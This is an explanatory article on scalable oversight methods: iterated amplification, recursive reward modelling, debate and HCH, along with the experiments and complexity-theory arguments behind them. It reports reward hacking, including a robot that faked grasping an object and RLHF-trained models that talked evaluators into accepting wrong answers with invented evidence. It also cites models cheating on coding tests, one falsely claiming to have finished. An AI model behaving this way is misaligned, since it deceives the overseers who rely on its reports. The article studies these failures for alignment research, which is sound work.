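# Building human-level reasoning from simpler AI components: amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate

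## The problem of supervising work that no one can judge

Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate are methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results no person can judge unaided. Researchers, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed all three in 2018. The methods work differently, but each splits the judging into pieces small enough for a person to handle and uses AI systems to help with the rest.

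Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate belong to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, *AI Alignment*, 2023). Within alignment, they are methods of scalable oversight, which aims to let an overseer supervise a system more capable than itself. The overseer is the person, or the weaker model standing in for one, whose judgment supplies the training signal. Some researchers use the term "scalable oversight" more loosely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces it to a 2016 definition that concerned only the efficient use of scarce human attention. The 2018 proposals address a harder problem, because more attention would not help a person who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

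### Learning from demonstrations and ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text, and at that stage it does not really answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from a large Meta model at this stage. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

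Developers correct this partly with demonstrations, which are good answers that people write and the model learns to imitate. Annotators also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual mathematical form, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when answer 1 scores one point higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

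People can use ratings to train AI systems on tasks they cannot demonstrate. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 human comparisons. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei use the backflip as their example of a task that people cannot perform but can judge when they see it.

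But training raises the score, which is only a proxy for what people want. Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting errors in the judge or reward model instead of doing the task well. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to hold it. Because somebody could notice that the hand was empty, the researchers were able to fix the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the raters see depth.

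In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's work under time limits. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. On the passages, with a reward model built from a popular public source of human votes, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. When both versions got a question wrong, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the answers from before RLHF and 70.2% of those from after. In programming, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence, and at writing faulty programs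 that passed the few simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

The study used small models and judges working under a time limit. In the programming half, the training reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem, an automatic stand-in for human raters. The tasks could still be judged, because people without a time limit had already settled the right answers, and this let Wen and colleagues count the mistakes. If no one could judge the work even with unlimited time, the same drift could happen and no one could measure it.

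Developers now also train models on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as comparing an answer with a known one. This removes the rater who can be fooled, but it requires an answer key or a test, and models can cheat on tests too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are a harsh setting, and cheating is easy to detect in them because the tester knows that no honest solution exists.

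Bowkis and colleagues take seriously the hope that a model trained on enough checkable tasks will also do well on uncheckable ones, but they doubt the evidence for it. For instance, models write well even though good writing has no answer key, but people can recognise good writing, so human ratings are enough to explain the success. The worrying tasks are those that lack clear criteria and that people also systematically misjudge. To confirm that a skill has carried over to such a task, someone would have to evaluate the work, which people cannot reliably do in the first place.

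### Two designs for a transit system

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of training an AI system to judge which of two designs for a city's public transport system is better. Experts could compare many pairs of designs for the model to imitate, but their comparisons may be far from the best possible, and the model would learn their mistakes. People could instead rate the model's choices, but a rater who cannot tell which design is better cannot tell whether the model chose correctly. Waiting to see how the designs perform once the city has built them would delay each data point by about ten years.

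Christiano and colleagues call a task "beyond human scale" when one person can neither do it nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's work. Their examples include setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. A tempting shortcut is to train a system on something quick to measure, such as how satisfied a railway's users say they are. A system that optimizes hard for that number may score as well by keeping up false appearances or manipulating the users as by running good trains.

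Their alternative is to split the question into which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. These questions can be split again. Usefulness depends on which groups of riders each design serves badly, how often the trains will be late, and a forecast of demand. To forecast demand, someone has to look up present use, correct for measurement errors and extend the trend. To estimate cost, someone has to find comparable projects and estimate how this one differs. After enough splitting, a person can answer the questions, or at least check the answers.

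Not all of the questions are factual. To combine the answers, somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable and how much weight to give a cost today against a cost in thirty years. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will pick up these value judgments while it learns to forecast and estimate, since it learns from a person who makes them.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

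All three proposals rely on an observation from computer science that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. For example, a naive search for a round trip that visits each of 20 towns exactly once, using only the roads on a map, might have to try about 60 million billion routes. Checking a finished route only requires looking up 20 stretches of road and making sure that no town appears twice. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use this puzzle to explain why a person might train an agent to do what the person cannot.

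Computer scientists describe a problem's difficulty by how the work of solving it grows with its size, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. When n is 60, n² is 3,600, while 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion, which is why computer scientists roughly equate "feasible" with polynomial time. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, "Does this map have a round trip?" is in NP, with the route as the evidence. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

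PSPACE is a wider class. It contains the problems that can be solved using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the solution takes. An example is deciding who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns, if both sides play perfectly. A program can play out every possible game, one after another, reusing the same memory, though this may take longer than the age of the universe. There is no obvious short piece of evidence that Black wins, because a full strategy for Black must contain a reply to every move White might make.

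Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of supervising a model. If a polynomial-time algorithm stands in for the person, demonstration corresponds to P, since the model learns only what the person can already do. Rating corresponds to NP, since the model finds an answer and the person checks it. They hope debate will let a judge decide problems in PSPACE. They rightly call this only an analogy, since a person is not an algorithm with known limits and "which transit system is better?" is not a formal problem.

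Checking an answer is not always easier than finding it. Leike and colleagues point out that the two are equally hard when the answer is a bare yes or no. They propose asking for an explanation as well, because following an explanation is usually easier than producing one. This is plausible for transit systems, but the results of Wen and colleagues show that a persuasive explanation can also make a wrong answer easier to accept.

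### The three proposals and the induction they share

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, which repeats two steps. In the first, amplification, an overseer answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, so that the group answers better than one copy does. The second, distillation, trains one model to give the slower group's answers directly.

Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, keeps human ratings but gives the person doing the rating AI assistants. For example, a person judging a long novel written by an AI system might rely on agents that summarise the plot and check the grammar, each trained on its narrower task with human feedback.

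In debate, two models argue before a weaker judge, and the winner receives a reward. Irving and colleagues base this method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Amplification and recursive reward modelling rest on an argument similar to mathematical induction, and debate can be used in the same way. A person starts with a system weak enough to check thoroughly and uses it to help supervise a slightly stronger one. If that supervision is sound, the stronger system can also be trusted and can help supervise the next. Leike and colleagues compare this process to induction, on the condition that errors stay bounded. The condition matters because, unlike in a proof by induction, no step guarantees that the next system is trustworthy. The argument also hasn't been publicly tested at full scale. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*,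 there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such methods in production.

The induction is supposed to carry both reasoning and values from each system to the next, more capable one. Human-level reasoning means answering questions as well as a capable person who had time to study them, including questions with no answer key. Values are the standards by which the overseer would judge an answer good after enough thought: what counts as a benefit, which risks are worth running, whose inconvenience matters. This definition leaves open who the overseer should be and how to reconcile overseers who disagree, and Leike and colleagues explicitly set those questions aside.

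Whether combining weak components can produce a capable model is a separate question from whether it can produce trustworthy supervision, and success with one does not guarantee the other. A model might come to understand transit systems better than any planner, however it was trained, and still recommend the design that its raters were already inclined to like.

### Four conditions

**Hard questions can be split.** Christiano and colleagues argue that the split need not be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the next model still has something to learn from. They also point to human organisations, which often outperform individuals despite office politics that copies of a model would not have. Bowkis and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that some of the pieces will themselves require judgment on which experts disagree, so splitting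 helps only if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They regard it as an open question whether this is true of the research tasks they consider.

Building answers from sub-answers works only if errors do not pile up. Suppose an answer needs five sub-answers, all of them correct, and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The answer is then right about 95% of the time. With a second level built the same way, the figure falls to 78%, and with a third, to 28%. Errors usually accumulate more slowly on real questions, since an overseer can notice that two sub-answers conflict and ask again. When Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on small algorithmic puzzles, each extra level reduced accuracy only slightly. Leike and colleagues suggest training agents to look for one another's mistakes, but they leave open whether errors grow or die out from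 one level to the next.

In amplification, a group of copies may reach an excellent verdict on the two transit designs by working through dozens of subquestions. The distilled model is trained to reach that verdict directly, and it need not reason the way the group did. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than considering it whole. But it also means that a person who has checked the group's reasoning has not checked the model's. The other two methods have a similar difficulty. In recursive reward modelling, an agent may not learn the intended behaviour even if the reward is correct, and in debate, the debaters may not learn the best play.

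Honest answers about the parts of a plan can still lead to a wrong judgement of the whole. In evaluating a transit plan, one copy of a model may estimate construction costs honestly and another may forecast ridership honestly, while nobody asks whose homes stand on the route. Leike and colleagues warn that if an evaluation leaves out some aspect of a task, training may push that aspect in any direction. Even when the questions cover everything, the answers can be combined badly. If the estimates of ridership, revenue and crowding all rest on the same population forecast, three reassuring answers provide little more evidence than one, and an overseer who counts them as three will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues think existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another like this.

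## How iterated amplification trains a model

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues turned amplification and distillation into an algorithm and tested it on five small puzzles. The algorithm needs an overseer, H, and a model in training, X. They write Amplify^H(X) for H working with several copies of X, and X learns from the group's answers.

H answers a question by delegating subquestions to copies of X. H asks one subquestion, reads the answer and asks another. After a fixed number of exchanges, H answers the original question. The copies don't have to work at the same time, so H can choose each subquestion based on the answers so far.

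At first X answers at random and is no help to H. But H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those questions too. Every improvement in X also improves the group that X is learning from, so the group continues to give better answers than X can give alone.

### From the overseer's decisions to training data

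A model of this kind needs millions of examples, and no person could sit through that many rounds of questions and answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore train another model, H′, to imitate H's part in the conversation. Four processes run side by side:

1. The real H answers a question Q with X's help, and the program stores a transcript, τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A). Here Q₁ to Q_k are H's subquestions, A₁ to A_k are X's answers, and A is H's final answer.
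2. H′ learns to predict the parts of the transcript that H wrote, which are the subquestions and the final answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. This produces pairs (Q, A).
4. X learns to give the answer A when it sees only the question Q, without the subquestions.

Christiano and colleagues expect H′ to need far less data from a person than X would, because H′ only has to learn how to ask subquestions and combine the answers, not how to solve whole problems. But H has to keep providing new transcripts throughout training, because X's answers change as it improves and H may respond to them differently.

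H also doesn't need to take in all the material a question is about. For example, a person who hasn't read a hundred-page design document can still split a question about its largest risks, and can keep splitting until each piece depends on one isolated fact. In the experiments, H never saw all the facts of a puzzle at once. It could ask for single facts, which the program supplied correctly, and it left everything else to X.

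### One level of splitting, and the 13th power

In principle, H′ could keep splitting subquestions until it reached questions that need no help. With five subquestions each time, five levels of splitting would produce 3,125 questions at the bottom for a single training example. Christiano and colleagues split only once, and X answers the subquestions directly, since it has already trained on easier questions of the same kind. Each example therefore takes the same few calls, however deep the full tree would be. Over many rounds, if all goes well, X comes to approximate an exponentially large team of copies of H, the ideal from which the theory of amplification starts.

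One of the five puzzles is small enough to work by hand. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a list to an item in the same list, and never sends two items to the same place. The puzzle asks where an item ends up after several applications of the rule, and σ¹³(x) means the place that x reaches after thirteen. H splits such questions with two formulas, one for even powers and one for odd:

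σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

In an example with eight items, σ sends 1 to 4, 2 to 8, 3 to 6, 4 to 7, 5 to 3, 6 to 1, 7 to 2 and 8 to 5. To find σ¹³(1), H uses the formula for odd powers with k = 6, because 13 = 2 × 6 + 1.

- H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X answers 3.
- H asks X for σ⁶(3), and X answers 8.
- H looks up σ(8), which is 5.

So σ¹³(1) = 5. Following the rule step by step from 1 gives 4, 7, 2, 8, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2, 8 and 5, which agrees.

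X could answer the questions about σ⁶ because it had been trained on such questions earlier. At that stage, H used the even formula, asking for σ³(1), which is 2, and then σ³(2), which is 3. H needs no help from X with σ³, since H can look up that 1 goes to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 2. X therefore learns the lower powers first. In the experiment, the group quickly became almost perfect at squares and cubes, and learned the higher powers later.

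Without X, the formulas would save no lookups. Fully expanded, the recursion takes 13 lookups for the 13th power and 63 for the 63rd, as many as stepping through the rule. When X computes the smaller powers, either question takes two calls to X and one lookup.

H can't tell from this exchange whether X was right. If X had answered 2 for σ⁶(1), H would have asked for σ⁶(2), received 4, and reported 7. Because a permutation never sends two items to the same place, one wrong intermediate value makes the final answer wrong unless a second mistake cancels it. For the shortest-path puzzle, Christiano and colleagues wrote a more careful H. When X names the next point on a route, H checks that a link leads there and returns a question mark if none does. This H can catch some errors, but only those that its way of splitting the question lets it notice.

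Once X has learned to answer σ¹³(1), it answers directly and may use a method that doesn't involve σ⁶. Training included σ⁶(1) as a separate question, but no example presented it as a step towards σ¹³(1). Christiano and colleagues count this freedom to use a different method as an advantage of distillation.

### The five puzzles

In each puzzle, X receives a set of facts and has to answer questions about them. A short program that can split the questions serves as H in place of a person.

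| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after up to 63 applications of a permutation? | Ask two questions about half the power, and look up one more step if the power is odd | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of definitions that refer to each other? | Look up its definition, ask for the two variables in it, and look up the result | 6,000 |
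| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point from another in a network of one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

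Christiano and colleagues compared this with supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains on the correct answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification reached similar accuracy with, at worst, a modest slowdown, although H answered only 6,000 to 24,000 calls per puzzle. X still trained on a vast number of question-and-answer pairs, but H′ and X generated them, so the overseer had to supply much less.

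Generating those pairs roughly doubled the computation per question. To make one pair, the program calls X and H′ between three and ten times. It then trains X on that pair about ten times before discarding it, so making a pair takes about as much computation as training on it. If X trained on each pair only once, generating the pairs would take around ten times as much computation as training on them.

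The procedure could also have been unstable, since X was learning from a group made up largely of X. To steady it, Christiano and colleagues had H′ use a running average of recent versions of X as its assistant instead of the newest version. The puzzles also grew from 8 items to 64 during training, with each increase coming when X could predict 85% of the answers in its own training data. Those answers came from H′ and X, so the rule for increasing the size didn't use an answer key either.

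The experiments show that a model can learn a fairly complex skill when its teacher supplies only the rule for splitting questions, and that errors need not prevent it from learning. But H in these experiments was a hand-written program that always split the question as its programmer intended. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it.

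They also chose puzzles whose right answers a computer can calculate, which let them measure accuracy but meant they tested the method on problems that can be solved without it. The puzzles involve no value judgments either. When H adds two sums in the wildcard puzzle, it doesn't have to decide how much a late train matters to a commuter. The experiments therefore didn't test the hope that X will absorb an overseer's values along with the overseer's method.

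The pool of questions is another, less obvious simplification. X can only help with subquestions if it has trained on questions like them, so the pool has to include every kind of subquestion that H might ask. For permutations this happens automatically, because a question about the 13th power leads to one of the same kind about the 6th. For a transit system, whoever builds the pool would have to anticipate subquestions such as how the city financed its last bridge.

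### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

A similar loop had already worked in board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game where two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A neural network, the apprentice, picks moves quickly, while a tree search, the expert, examines many possible continuations before choosing a move. The apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices. Once improved, it guides the search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger too.

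In one test, a search guided by a trained apprentice beat the same search without guidance in 97% of games, while doubling the number of simulated games in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original. Later in training, apprentices that did no searching could outplay experts from earlier rounds. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both used 10,000 search steps per move.

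DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the idea to chess, shogi and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a network that looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Search uses both to produce better move probabilities, π. The program plays itself to the end of the game, and the rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces the quantity

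l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The middle term is distillation, because it pulls the network's instant move choices towards the choices that search made. The term (z − v)² pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. After four hours of training, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

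Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, compared iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go. Tree search corresponds to amplification, and training the network to predict the search's results corresponds to distillation. He found the example encouraging for alignment because this kind of loop needs only a way to improve a system's decisions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. Christiano did not think tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would preserve a system's goals, but he suggested that letting a system think for longer might, if its goals were close to right at the start.

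The analogy with AlphaZero fails at z, the outcome of the game. The rules determine a winner even when both players move at random, so game results can correct AlphaZero's forecasts when they become unrealistic. Iterated amplification has no such external objective. The standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H combines the subanswers. If H habitually gives too little weight to the cost of construction, X learns to do the same, and further rounds of training will not correct the error.

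In the discussion below Christiano's post, one participant granted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another pointed out that amplification has some grounding too, because H answers without the model's help at the bottom of the recursion. In the puzzles, this grounding came from fact lookups, which are correct by construction, unlike a person's unaided judgment about a transit system.

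### How far reasoning models follow the loop

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, was an early example. The philosopher Toby Ord connected such models with iterated amplification in his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Inference scaling means using more computation each time a model answers a question. Ord argued that companies could also use this extra computation during training, to produce better material for the next model to learn from.

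His precedent was AlphaGo Zero. Within 72 hours of training, it could win 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games against itself, because the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. On the Elo scale, which rates players of such games, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. The final system was rated 5,185 with search, while the network alone was rated 3,055, roughly the strength of a human professional. Distillation had greatly improved the network, but it was still more than 2,000 points behind the amplified system, which used search.

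For language models, Ord's version of the loop would start from an ordinary model such as GPT-4o. Amplification would let it reason at length before it answers. Distillation would train a new model to give the same final answer without the hidden reasoning, and the new model would then reason at length to begin the next round. Ord cautioned that the gains might level off quickly, each round might need a much larger model, or the engineering might take years.

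The usual training of reasoning models only partly resembles this loop. The model attempts a problem many times, and training with verifiable rewards makes the successful chains of reasoning more likely. As in distillation, the model learns from the good results of slow thinking. But it learns to produce the chain of reasoning, whereas X in iterated amplification learns to answer without it. The reasoning model gets better at thinking for a long time, but still has to do that thinking each time it is used.

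In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer chains of thought. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it started from. He first estimated how well the reasoning model would do if it wrote no more than the older model. He took the improvement at that length as his estimate of what training alone had added, and attributed the rest to longer chains.

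| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad-style mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

In the 2018 paper's terms, the gain at the same length is closest to distillation, and the gain from longer chains is amplification, which must be repeated for every question. On the first test, the longest chains cost about 30 times as much to generate as answers of the older model's length. If the percentages are right, these models had distilled rather little of what they could work out with long chains.

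The effects of training and longer thinking are harder to separate than the table suggests. As Ord acknowledges, training also taught the model to use long chains productively, so some of the gains in the third column are due to training. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about half each. Ord's figure for longer thinking is higher partly because he corrected for the fact that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Still, his estimate rests on one pair of models, now several generations old, and on an assumption about how they are related.

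Others doubt that the pattern will last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little public evidence on scaling up this kind of training. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model that costs more to run on a larger task is not necessarily relying more on inference, since a person would also charge more for that task. The post reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a person would cost, and suggests that most of the recent progress was probably of a different kind. Ord might be wrong about the trend even if he is right about the two models he measured.

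None of these estimates separates the effect of verifiable rewards from that of human decomposition, but the usual training involves little human decomposition because nobody takes the role of H. The model may well split a problem into pieces as it reasons, and it presumably learned some of that habit from worked solutions written by people. But reinforcement learning strengthens the ways of splitting that lead to correct answers. Reasoning models are therefore much closer to AlphaZero than to Amplify^H(X), because correct answers provide the training signal, as wins and losses do for AlphaZero in chess.

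Developers have had good reason to prefer an answer key. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* quotes the Chinese company DeepSeek on how it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero. DeepSeek chose not to have a neural network score the model's answers or reasoning steps, because it found that such a scorer may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. An automatic check is harder to fool but not immune, as shown by the models that tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks in 2026.

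The benefits are therefore likely to be uneven. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* predicted that these models would become superhuman at abstract problems whose answers are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, well before they could operate a computer reliably. All three of the tests Ord used have answer keys, so high scores on them don't show how well a model handles questions without one.

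Ord did consider such questions. For essays, he suggested, a company could have a model write many drafts, revise them over several rounds, and rate them for originality and insight, so that only the best would go into the next model's training data. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the cost of running models through one broad set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, and good reasoning to train on is getting cheaper along with it. But the essay scheme replaces the answer key with a rating of insight, so it again needs an overseer, whether a person or a model, who can recognise insight. For essays or transit designs, more drafts and longer reasoning can give the overseer better options, but the next model will still learn whatever the overseer prefers.

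## The ideal that amplification approximates

If every round of distillation were perfect, iterated amplification would produce a model that answers like an enormous hierarchy of overseers. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in 2016, describes this hierarchy. Its name is recursive, since HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH". The definition is easiest to state by depth:

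- HCH₀ is a person, H, who answers a question alone in a fixed time, such as an hour.
- HCHₙ is the same person with the same amount of time, who may also put subquestions to copies of HCHₙ₋₁ and read their answers.

Suppose each person asks ten subquestions and the depth is six. One person answers the original question, ten answer that person's subquestions, a hundred answer theirs, and so on down to a million people who answer without help. Nobody could run such a tree. It would need 1,111,111 people, who at an hour each would put more than 500 years of full-time work into one question. They would also have to be copies of a single person, each paused while waiting for an answer.

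Christiano's own definition of HCH sets no depth limit. H consults a machine that answers exactly as H would with the machine's help. Readers of the post asked how this ends. It ends if H answers easy questions directly and splits hard ones into smaller ones. But if H always passes the question on unchanged and repeats the reply, any reply satisfies the definition. One reader suggested a worse case, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is uniquely defined only if the chain of questions ends, and that ruling out bad solutions would take work. A finite depth removes the ambiguity because the people at the bottom have to answer alone, although a harmful answer could still spread upwards from there.

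Christiano saw HCH as the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", roughly what the person would conclude with far more time and help. He also thought that a cautious H, who refuses to act on strange subanswers, makes the tree less capable but more likely to reflect H's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could make the tree both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

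### How training could imitate the tree

Each round of training adds one level to the tree. Suppose the first model, X₀, answers exactly as H does alone. H working with copies of X₀ is then HCH₁. If X₁ learns to imitate that group perfectly, H working with copies of X₁ is HCH₂. If imitation stays perfect, after six rounds the model X₆ answers like the tree of 1,111,111 people, although each round needs only H and ten copies of the current model. With only two subquestions per person, the model after 99 rounds would answer like a tree of about 10³⁰ people.

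Christiano (2019) argues in *Capability amplification* that, under some technical assumptions, this sequence converges to a fixed point very similar to HCH. No computer could calculate the fixed point, but it has a short definition in terms of H. It also limits what amplification can achieve, because no number of rounds will produce a model that can do something the ideal tree can't.

Training may also produce a model that falls far short of HCH. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the model matches HCH only if it is infinitely large and trained on infinite data for infinite time (Hubinger, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, 2020).

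Factoring shows how strong the assumption of perfect imitation is. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, chosen so that no known method could factor it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. One of the primes has at most 300 digits. H asks ten copies to look for it, giving each a different first digit. Each copy does the same with the second digit, and after 300 levels each copy at the bottom has one candidate to test by division. The ideal tree would find the factor, but only by trying 10³⁰⁰ candidates. A model imitating the tree would have to give the same answer in one go, which it could not learn to do unless there were a much faster way to factor.

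Christiano defines a version of HCH that someone could build by using an algorithm to predict what H would say after consulting that same algorithm. This version can't be more capable than the algorithm, and he guessed that it would be less capable.

### Messages, memory and pointers

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, lists ways for copies of one person, H, to work together. Each copy has 15 minutes, and the whole group has a budget of n calls to H. The copies can work one after another, each leaving notes for the next, or they can delegate, as in HCH. To work out 351 × 5,019, H might ask for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, decide how much of the remaining budget each subquestion may use, and then add the results.

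In the plain version, now usually called weak HCH, each copy of H answers one question and disappears. Everything the copy needs has to fit into a message that H can read in the time available. This rules out even some simple tasks. Weak HCH couldn't sort a list of a million items, for example, because the first copy wouldn't have time to read the list. Allowing longer messages helps only until H runs out of time to read them.

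Pointers remove this limit. A pointer is a label for a piece of text that H has not opened. H can open it or pass it on unread, and the text may contain more pointers. For example, H could receive a whole book as its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

Strong HCH also lets H return to a copy consulted earlier. The copy remembers the previous exchange, and H can send other people a pointer to it so they can consult it too. This loosens the restriction to short pieces of thinking, since a copy that receives fifty messages at 15 minutes each has worked on the problem for more than twelve hours. No one can restore a real worker's earlier state of mind and ask a different follow-up. Ought proposes giving the follow-up to another worker, who reads the written record but doesn't have anything the first worker understood and didn't write down.

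Short messages and pointers may also protect H. If reading a whole text might lead H astray, for instance because it is manipulative, several copies of H can each examine a small part instead. But then nobody sees the whole text. Ought warns that each person may act sensibly on what they can see while the group goes wrong.

### What the tree could compute

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extends Irving and colleagues' comparison with complexity classes to other training methods, again with a polynomial-time algorithm in place of the person. He assumes that the model can be arbitrarily powerful, that training finds the best possible model, and that H can question the model during training, taking only the time needed to write each question and read the answer. A method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy under which the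 best possible model always answers correctly.

| Class | What it contains | Method shown to access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems solvable in polynomial time | Imitating H alone |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Problems solvable in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps | Weak HCH, recursive reward modelling |
| R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly in the end | Strong HCH |

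These results are lower bounds, so a method might reach a larger complexity class than the one in its row. Hubinger first proved a lower bound of PSPACE for both weak HCH and recursive reward modelling, then raised both to EXP in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020).

In the proofs, H simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a moving head reads and rewrites symbols on a tape. In the PSPACE proof, each copy of H receives a description of the whole tape, carries out one step and passes the new tape to the next copy. This works as long as the tape fits into a message. In the EXP proof, H instead asks about small parts of the tape. To find out what the head reads at step 1,000,000, H needs only the state of the machine and a few nearby symbols at step 999,999. H asks for those, and each copy does the same for the step before, back to the start. Even with a billion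 billion steps, H only has to write down a step's number, which has at most 19 digits.

With pointers, H can store the tape as a chain of linked pieces and open only the piece under the head. This lets the tape grow without limit, so strong HCH can reach R. Ought reached the same conclusion about any scheme that combines delegation with pointers.

These trees are as deep as the computation is long, because each question about one step leads to questions about the step before. A computation of a billion billion steps needs a billion billion levels, and if each round of training adds one level, it needs that many rounds too. The proofs leave out these training rounds by assuming that the model is already optimal. If the depth of a weak HCH tree grew only polynomially, one computer could work through it branch by branch, reusing the same memory, so the tree could solve only problems in PSPACE.

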